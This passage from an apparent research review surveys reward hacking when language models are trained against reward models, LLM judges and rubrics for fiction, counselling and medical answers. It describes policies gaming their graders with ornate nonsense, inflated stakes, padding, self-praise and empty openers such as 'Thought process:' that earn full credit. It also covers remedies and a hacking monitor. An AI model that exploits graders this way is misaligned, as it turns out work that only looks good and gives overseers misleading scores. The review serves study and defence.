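The 78% also applies only to stories that people wrote. To test the reward model on machine prose, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model picked the best and worst of each set. The 46 people who compared these pairs chose the model's favorite 56.4% of the time, a small margin given that each pair was supposed to be the best and worst of 64. The reward model was also tested on five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of machine-written and edited text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them,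 about chance, and 66.8% on the fifth. A policy in training produces machine prose, so these weaker results better indicate how the grader would perform during training.

*StoryAlign* tests graders on a harder choice. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt and four stories, and the grader has to give its highest score to the story the benchmark marks as best, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the existing graders, scored 66.3%. The best of eight ready-made reward models scored 49.7%, and four scored below 25%, the lowest at 14.9%. Those four did worse than chance, which means they regularly ranked another story above the preferred one.

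Most of the stories in the benchmark come from language models, but for some prompts a person wrote the preferred story and models wrote the other three. Existing graders did markedly worse on these items, which *StoryAlign* interprets as a tendency to prefer machine-written stories. Training against graders with that tendency would do little to move a policy towards the way people write. The evidence is indirect, though, because the benchmark has no matching set in which readers preferred a machine's story to a person's. The result therefore does not fully separate a preference for machine prose from some other difficulty with human stories. Language models also helped to make the labels. Four models ranked the machine-written stories, and people checked the rankings or, where the models strongly disagreed, ranked the stories themselves.

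The scores also vary with how the stories differ. GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73.3% of the time when that story stood out mainly for its fluency, but only about 63% of the time when it stood out for coherence or creativity.

### Adding ornament and taking it away

Two experiments on LLM judges seem to contradict each other. One suggests that a judge gives high marks to literary-sounding words even when they make almost no sense, while the other suggests that fancy words hardly affect the marks.

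Christoph Heilig, of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate versions of a short text out of 10 for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an agency report from March 2026, describes his work, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The original text was "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Heilig altered it with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions made almost no sense, including one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models rated such text highly, even with their reasoning features switched on. Inserting similar nonsense into an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

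After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. If so, ratings of those phrases may be poor evidence of how the later models would rate new nonsense.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, accepted that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgement but doubted that people are so different. The Star quotes him as saying that nearly all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. Readers do sometimes admire what they can't follow, though finding out how often would require human ratings of the same sentences. But even if people were just as easy to fool, the judge's weakness would matter more in training, because the same judge scores thousands of answers and whatever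 fools it once will keep earning points. Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight are open to exploitation, and gave the example of journals that use language models to review submissions.

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and damaged them in six ways. In the vocabulary condition, he changed "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger". In the structure condition, he broke complex sentences into fragments. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored every version in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored each version once. DeepSeek R1 gave the originals 9 or 10 out of 10.

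| What Moëll damaged | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The effects differ widely between authors, which the averages don't show. Rewriting in a neutral voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. DeepSeek R1 often praised precise word choice when it explained its scores, although plainer words barely changed them. Its explanations are therefore a poor guide to what affects its scores.

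The damaged passages may have scored higher because they came from famous works. In a separate part of the study, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work while reasoning about four of five famous openings, and a judge that recognizes *Beloved* may mark it down less for a few plain words. Moëll acknowledges this, and also that he had no human ratings for comparison and made all the changes by hand.

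Taken at face value, a small loss from plainer words sits badly with high marks for ornate nonsense. But adding ornament to plain prose and removing some from rich prose need not have equal and opposite effects. Suppose a judge gives 4 points to any competent text and up to 5 more for ornament, with each extra unit f of ornament earning less than the one before:

score = 4 + 5 × (1 − e^(−f))

Raising f from 0 to 1 adds 3.2 points to the score, whereas lowering it from 4 to 3 subtracts less than 0.2. A researcher who removed some ornament from rich prose would therefore conclude that ornament has little effect on this judge's scores, while one who added ornament to plain prose would conclude that it has a large effect, even though both measured correctly. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to either set of ratings.

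The results on structure also conflict less than they seem to. Moëll damaged structure by cutting long sentences into short ones, and his fully damaged version of *Beloved* includes "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." These sentences are very close in style to Heilig's man in the rain. In both experiments, the judges scored short declarative sentences lower than more elaborate ones. The loss of 2.78 points shows that sentence form affects the judge's scores, but it doesn't show that the judge follows the meaning.

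Neither study isolates the effect of meaning on the grade. Heilig's extreme versions gained ornament and lost sense at the same time, while the passages in Moëll's study lost ornament but remained more or less intelligible. Isolating it would require taking an unfamiliar literary passage and scrambling only its meaning, while keeping its long sentences, rhythm and rich vocabulary. A judge that tracked coherence would grade the scrambled version much lower. The two studies also used different models, so part of the apparent conflict could be a difference between GPT and DeepSeek.

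### Judges that accept an empty answer

An LLM judge can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has the correct answer to compare against. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched. Some responses contained only an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", or a single punctuation mark. The team had discovered the problem in a collapsed training run, where the policy had stopped solving problems and was receiving full reward for short openings like these.

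The table gives the percentage of cases in which a judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

| Judge | School arithmetic | Harder school mathematics | Olympiad-level mathematics | Questions from many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 | 28.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
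| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

Every judge in the table was vulnerable on at least one problem set, though their weaknesses differed. Claude 4 Sonnet seldom accepted "Thought process:" as an answer on school arithmetic, but it accepted a single blank space on 57.7% of the harder school problems. The judges were fooled by answers that had the form of a solution but no content, since worked solutions often begin with words like "Thought process:". These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

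High accuracy on normal answers did not mean that a judge would reject empty ones. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.80. Across ten empty responses and five sets of questions, the larger model accepted the empty responses 66.8% of the time and the smaller one 12.6%. Within this family of models, the rate of false acceptance went up and down as size increased, and judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance of accuracy and resistance to empty responses.

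Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, but this did not reliably help. It lowered the larger Qwen model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better in mathematics. On school arithmetic, the larger model's average fell from 87.6% to zero. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

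Retraining the judge worked best. The team took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the empty responses at most 2.9% of the time on any set, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. Nobody had to assess the new examples individually, because the first sentence of a solution almost never contains the solution. Cutting stories short would not produce equivalent examples of empty writing, because an ornate story can be complete and still have nothing in it.

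## What happens when a model is trained to please a reward model?

A grader's weaknesses only matter in training if the policy learns to exploit them. Baldo and colleagues tested whether this happens with the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes. They used its score as the only reward for a policy writing short stories, and tracked the stories' quality as the score rose.

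### A run against a grader of fiction

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model that Alibaba had already released. Training with a variant of GRPO lasted 200 steps, and at each step the policy wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. No human had to read any of the roughly 100,000 stories this produced.

The team estimated quality with EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, a benchmark that played no part in this training. At intervals, the policy wrote 96 stories for the benchmark, and an LLM judge marked each one from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria describe faults, so higher marks on them lower the score. The benchmark averages all the marks and rescales the result to a scale of 0 to 100.

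The reward rose steadily, but the benchmark score climbed to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the last step. That counts as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Whether it also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on how well the policy wrote before training.

The score fell by only four points in a hundred, but the stories changed a great deal. By the end, almost all of them contained the word "galactic". Baldo and colleagues counted this on 971 prompts from outside the training set and describe it as a collapse to one theme regardless of the prompt. Like the reward model, EQ-Bench's judge marks one story at a time, so the score doesn't measure the repetition a reader would notice after asking for a ghost story and then a courtroom drama and getting the same galactic theme in both.

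Nobody has tested why stories with "galactic" in them scored well. A modest preference for large stakes might be enough, since training can make a feature with a small scoring advantage appear in nearly every story.

The repetition also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of these reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% at the end. According to the paper, patterns that earn reward in a story can carry over to the reasoning because the story depends on it. A policy that has identified the forum could also aim at its voters' taste, which this reward model predicts, but the count alone doesn't show that the policy did so. The paper warns that collapsed reasoning may be less useful to people who read traces to monitor a model, though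 in this case the repeated phrase would have given a developer a useful clue.

### Fifteen faults and what they imitate

A second run used the same policy and reward model. Every five steps, a more capable language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of stories and described faults that seemed to earn high scores. This run also penalised the faults, by a method explained below. The table lists each fault by the step at which GLM 5.2 described it. The right-hand column is an interpretation that does not come from the paper.

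| Step | Fault | Mark of good fiction it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts or repeats itself | Subtext |
| 15 | Garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in mid-sentence | None |
| 25, 45 | Well over 2,000 words, with extra scenes and epilogues | A fully developed narrative |
| 30 | Successive confrontations that all make the same point | Rising action |
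| 40 | Stakes that grow to planetary or cosmic size | Something important at stake |
| 50 | Paragraphs of sentimental summary after the story is over | A resonant ending |
| 55 | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures | Serious ideas |
| 85 | A whole society built as an allegory for one emotional lesson | Symbolism |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain | A recurring motif |
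| 95 | An opponent who gives in after one short speech | A character who changes |
| 100 | A protagonist who founds a worldwide movement over decades | Actions with lasting consequences |
| 110 | Characters or things whose names change partway through | None |
| 135 | A twist showing that a harmful act was secretly heroic | A surprise that changes what came before |
| 175 | System logs and classified documents set into the prose | Storytelling through documents |
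| 180 | Revelations that each lead straight to another | Gradual discovery |

Thirteen of the fifteen resemble something a writing teacher might recommend, and the late twist comes closest. Fein and colleagues had noticed surprising twists among the stories that Reddit readers preferred. In the faulty version, the protagonist feels guilty about some harm until a third character arrives to explain that the act saved many lives. This changes the meaning of earlier events, but only by removing the moral problem that made the story interesting. Inflated stakes are a cruder imitation. In one of GLM 5.2's examples, a sheep turns out to be a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent.

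The excess length probably has a separate cause. Fein and colleagues removed stories of more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) from their data, then balanced the rest for length. The balancing discourages the reward model from preferring longer stories within that limit. But the training data contained no stories of 2,500 words, and the policy began writing stories in that range.

The order of the table only roughly shows when the faults began. GLM 5.2 could add at most one fault to the list at a time, and the policy it examined was already avoiding the earlier ones. Its instructions also named "length inflation" first among the typical patterns to look for, so it did not identify excess length entirely independently.

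### The same failure in counselling

The team, most of whom work at Sword Health, repeated the experiment with a policy that writes a counsellor's replies. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of private conversations. The reward model had learned from annotations by clinical psychologists instead of anonymous voters.

The outside measure was *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another plays the counsellor. An LLM judge marks the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

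About half of the decline came from one criterion, AI-specific communication quality, which covers natural wording and avoiding formulaic replies. Its score fell from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Counting patterns shows the same change. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% during training. GLM 5.2 listed 20 possible faults in counselling replies, including stacked questions, unrequested lectures on how a technique works, and long restatements of what the client has just said. More than 90% of the final policy's replies had at least one of these faults, and the average was over four per reply, almost three times as many as at the start.

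In one conversation, a client mentions meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream together. The policy calls this a lovely image, repeats the details, asks what she was like "on that first date", and offers to change the subject. The reply mistakes an outing with a spouse for a first date, even though its praise, reflection, question and offer of a choice make it look like attentive listening.

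### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose a remedy called Dynalize, which keeps the reward model and subtracts points for faults as they emerge. For an answer y to a prompt x at training step t, the reward becomes

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ × Σ_j h_j(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum runs over the penalties active at that step, and h_j is 1 if a judge finds fault j in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The team set λ to 0.5, so each fault costs half a point.

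Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and the current penalties. Labels mark the answers that scored above their group's mean, because training reinforces those. GLM 5.2 looks for a fault among them and writes a title and a short description, precise enough for a judge to apply to one answer on its own. It must cite evidence from at least two groups. A second pass discards the proposal if it overlaps with an active penalty.

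A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new answer against the whole list. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled answer triggers it. The search for new faults runs in the background, so training never waits for GLM 5.2, but the smaller model's checks add computation for every answer.

Two penalties would lower the ornate library story's score from 2.2 to 1.2, still above the plain one's 1.0, and a third would lower it to 0.7. One penalty can therefore correct only a small error by the grader, although a story with many faults receives a penalty for each one.

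The effect of a penalty also depends on how common the fault is within a group, so faults are easier to remove early. If the penalty is 0.5 and 8 of 16 stories show the fault, the mean reward falls by 0.25, so the faulty stories lose 0.25 of advantage and the others gain 0.25. If all 16 show it, the mean falls by 0.5 and no story's advantage changes. Once nearly every story contained "galactic", many groups would have had no story without it to reinforce.

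| Run | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The story-writing policy trained with penalties finished 5.7 points higher on EQ-Bench than the one trained without them, but the reward model scored its stories 1.26 lower. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means that about 78 in 100 readers would choose the story from the run without penalties.

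The gain from the penalties is smaller when compared with stopping ordinary training at its best point. In story writing, the ordinary run peaked at 58.9, which is 1.6 points below the final score with penalties. In counselling, the difference is 0.11. However, finding the best point requires a benchmark during training, and Dynalize works without one.

The penalised runs also finished below their own peaks. Some of the drop may be noise, because a peak is the best of many imperfect measurements, so even a run that had levelled off would probably end below it. The most common counselling faults never disappeared completely. The penalised policy's reply about the ice cream is shorter and gets right that the couple had simply met up, but it ends with a question about whether it was "a special place, or just a spontaneous thing". Offering the client a choice of answers is close to one of the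 habits on the list.

### Two repairs that did not prevent it

In the first counselling runs, the policy wrote a single reply to a conversation from the dataset, so the reward model's input never included the policy's earlier replies. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated client. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the mean of these scores. Longer conversations might discourage verbal habits, since the reward model could in principle give a fourth reply a lower score for opening with "Okay" when the previous three had done the same.

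Much as before, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Some of the old faults also came back, including asking several questions at once and offering ready-made answers to choose from. The reward model evidently did not penalise repetition enough, even with the repetition in its input. Its training data may have contained few conversations in which one side kept repeating itself.

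The other repair was to retrain the reward model on the faults that Dynalize had found. In each new training pair, the better reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the worse reply, to the same prompt, triggered at least one penalty. The team added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, at 78.6% against 78.5%.

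Training against the new reward model produced the same rise and fall in MindEval scores. GLM 5.2 described 15 faults in a penalised run with this reward model, and the paper says they were mostly different from the original ones. One was ending a conversation with a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", without acknowledging anything the client had said. Many of the faults in the new training pairs involved padding, so the reward model may have learned to favour short replies too strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair similarly overcorrected for lists.

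Judging by their descriptions, though, about six of the fifteen new faults closely match faults that the retraining had targeted. They include lecturing, restating the client's words and asking several questions at once, and one has the same title as before, "Stacked multi-part questions". The experiment therefore suggests that the policy found weaknesses the new pairs did not cover, and that 15,000 examples had not fully removed the weaknesses they did cover.

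### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Another way to change the reward is to have the grader read two answers side by side. *Writing-Zero*, from a team at Alibaba, took two copies of Qwen3-32B that had only been pretrained and trained them on writing requests, mostly in Chinese. One copy learned from an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The other learned from a pairwise grader, a language model that reads two answers, writes criteria to suit the request, criticises both answers and scores each from 0 to 10.

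To train the pairwise grader, the team first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticise 1,000 pairs of answers with known human preferences, showing it each pair in both orders. Claude tended to favour whichever answer came first, so they kept only the 500 pairs on which it agreed with the human choice both times. They trained the grader on these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the answer that people had preferred.

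The method picks one of the group's answers at random as a reference, and the grader compares every answer in the group with it. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 if it doesn't. When the reference is unusually good or bad, most answers get the same advantage and there is little to learn, so the method drops the prompt. In a group of 16, a split of 13 to 3 is lopsided enough for the prompt to be dropped. The reference always comes from the policy's latest answers, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

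On an internal set of creative-writing requests, the answers from the model trained on single scores averaged 1,872 in length, and the explanations of their own merits averaged 417. With the pairwise method, the answers averaged 1,292 and the explanations 58. *Writing-Zero* does not state the unit. It could be characters or tokens, since the data are mostly Chinese, but the proportions are the same either way. If the totals include the explanations, the explanations made up 22% of an answer in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

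The paper's samples, which come from a related pair of models, include such explanations. When asked for a text message that uses food metaphors to comfort a friend after a break-up, the model trained on single scores added a heading that called the message emotionally intelligent, and ended with an analysis of the metaphors and their effect. The pairwise model wrote only the message. But when asked for a farewell card to a cat, both models added notes on the card's design.

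One reason for the difference may be that the pairwise method caps the reward for any trick. An answer gets the same +1 whether it beats the reference narrowly or by a wide margin, so adding self-praise to an answer that already wins brings no extra reward. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it changed both the grader and the training algorithm. But it adds to the evidence that a grader's accuracy in matching human choices is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. On held-out pairs of creative writing, the pairwise grader agreed with human choices 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model.

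### Can we trust the measure of quality?

These experiments all infer a loss of quality from a second automated score, which can fail as badly as the reward. In *Writing-Zero*, the answers of the base model trained on single scores became largely unreadable gibberish during training. WritingBench, a public benchmark, still gave that model 8.87, the highest score in the comparison, while DeepSeek-R1 got 8.55. The team noticed the problem because they had read some of the answers and because a reward model of their own, trained on human preferences for the test requests, gave the trained model a low score.

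Baldo and colleagues use GLM 5.2's judgment as their measure of "true quality". In the story-writing runs, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and served as EQ-Bench's judge. If it marks stories down for something readers don't mind, such as documents set into the prose, it would write a penalty for them, the policy would drop them, and GLM 5.2 would then score the stories higher. Part of the 5.7-point gain could have come about this way, without any improvement that readers would notice.

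The ordinary run's fall from 58.9 to 54.8 isn't circular in the same way, because that policy never trained on GLM 5.2's penalties. The scores still reflect only one judge's opinion, but the count of "galactic" doesn't depend on a judge.

Two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also marked the counselling conversations. Both sets of marks showed the same early peak and decline, and put the penalised policy ahead over the last 50 steps by 0.46 and 0.64 points respectively, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's marks. The counselling results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of GLM 5.2's marking, although GLM 5.2 also played the patients in those conversations. The paper reports no similar check for the stories.

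Some human evidence also supports the counselling measure. Pombal and colleagues compared MindEval's original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with four psychologists. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53% to 76% of the time on which of two models had treated the same simulated patient better. The judge agreed with individual psychologists 56% to 77% of the time, about as often as the psychologists agreed with each other. Baldo and colleagues replaced that judge with GLM 5.2 to save money, and nobody has compared GLM 5.2 with the psychologists.

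EQ-Bench has weaker support. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and runs a competing leaderboard, says the benchmark's grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. One of its examples is a request for a story in the style of Rita Mae Brown about leaving high school for college. One answer crams four metaphors into its first five sentences and ends years after college. Several experts all preferred the other answer, but EQ-Bench's grader chose the overwritten one. The grader marked that answer down for verbosity and "poetic overload", but higher marks on the other criteria made up for it.

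Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault with automated grading, and it tested a grader based on Claude 3.7, not GLM 5.2. But its complaint fits a result from Fein and colleagues. In their test on machine-written stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted readers' choices no better than chance. If GLM 5.2 also overrates ornament, the real decline in the ordinary run would be larger than the four points measured on EQ-Bench.

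A blind human reading could settle much of this, but Baldo and colleagues report none. Readers would compare stories by the ordinary policy at its peak, the same policy at the end of training, and the penalised policy. This need not be expensive. If readers prefer one policy's stories 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would detect the difference in four experiments out of five.

The closest evidence comes from *Writing-Zero*, in which human raters compared two models trained from the same fine-tuned model. On 166 requests, they judged the pairwise-trained model better 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five, so the result is weak evidence for the pairwise method. The paper does not say whether the raters knew which model wrote each answer.

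Readers who compared only one pair of stories at a time would also miss the repetition, so at least some readers would need to see ten or twenty stories that the same policy wrote for unrelated prompts.

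## Do written checklists prevent it?

A reward model returns a number without reasons. When Baldo and colleagues' policy began putting "galactic" into almost every story, nobody could look up why the word raised the reward model's score. A rubric has lines that a developer can read, reweight or delete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say this is why rubrics are attractive for tasks with no checkable answer. The quality of a medical explanation depends on its accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, and a rubric can state each one separately.

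Good rubrics are expensive when experts write them, so developers often ask a language model to write the criteria for each prompt, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Armor*.

### What each criterion pays

In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the rubric reward, each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is negative for something the text should avoid. The judge's verdict g_k is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the text gets right:

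R = [Σ w_k g_k (positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (negative weights)] / Σ |w_k| (all weights)

Suppose a prompt asks for an essay on whether a city should make its buses free, and two answers come back.

| Criterion | Weight | Sound essay | Padded essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures cited support the conclusion | 5 | Yes | No |
| Defines its key terms | 2 | No | Yes |
| Names at least three groups affected | 2 | No | Yes |
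| Ends with a recommendation | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contradicts itself | −1 | No | No |

The sound essay scores (5 + 1)/12, or 0.50. The padded essay fails the most important criterion but makes up for it by meeting three easy ones, and scores (6 + 1)/12, or 0.58. Training will therefore make essays like the padded one more probable, even though the judge made no mistake.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Raising the share of essays whose figures support their conclusion from 20% to 40% would add 0.08 to the average reward. Raising the share that meet each of the three easy criteria from 30% to 90% would add 0.30 in total, and would probably take much less learning.

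This incentive is measurable before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, so deleting the key advice had no more effect on the reward than rewording the answer.

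### Credit for something that is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the text only appears to meet, or may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important.

To measure the judge's errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini judged one set of runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

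With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So late in training, most of the policy's apparent gains were credit that the panel thought undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. In medicine, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase under GPT-4o-mini.

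A language model sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the text met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the text never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

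In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it while leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to remove would inflate the first two figures, but the judges clearly relied on that content much less than they should have. Short strings that fool judges, such as "Thought process:", are an extreme case of the same weakness.

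The training reward did not reveal the decline. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while its training reward kept climbing. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

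### Quality that the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%.

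The panel also gave marks from 1 to 7 in the comparison without rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training. The researchers classified the criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way it could become bloated or misleading. The imbalance in the criteria fits the results, but the team presents the link as a correlation because they didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric.

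The instructions for the comparison without rubrics may also have widened the gap. The panel had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it isn't a neutral request for an overall opinion. No people took part in the comparison.

Some rubrics explicitly require padding. *Rubric Dropout* prints the 16 criteria for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. They require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a brief, direct statement of the age range. A parent would want only the age range, but an answer that gave nothing else would fail most of the criteria.

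### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are mixed together and nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to tell when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found a chosen feature, which was either certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of these four biases on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions.

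Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table divides the odds of finding the feature in good answers by the odds in poor ones, over the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a lower value means the feature was less common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
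| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features that rarely appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, training reinforces both, so the feature becomes more common before the bonus has had much effect. There were only six runs, but the policy exploited the features in the same order when the team changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

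Once hacking began, most of the features spread quickly. The format was the exception, perhaps because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Performance also fell on tasks outside the training. On WritingBench, the untrained model scored 4.5, a model trained on medical questions without a planted bias scored 4.1, and the model that had learned to praise itself scored 3.3. WritingBench scores are weak evidence, since near-gibberish received the highest score in the *Writing-Zero* experiment, but here they changed in the expected direction.

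The team also used the six runs to test a monitor they built, an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs without knowing which feature earns the bonus. Its best version dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six cases. However, the agent might do worse on a real judge's biases, which are much more complex than a planted one.

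### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* proposes removing randomly chosen criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a given prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. This is meant to keep a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning points at every step.

In the bus example, if a draw removes the criteria about affected groups and the recommendation, the sound essay leads 0.75 to 0.38. If it removes those about figures and key terms, the padded essay leads 1.00 to 0.20. Averaged over many draws, dropout leaves the relative weight of each criterion roughly unchanged. It mainly adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion.

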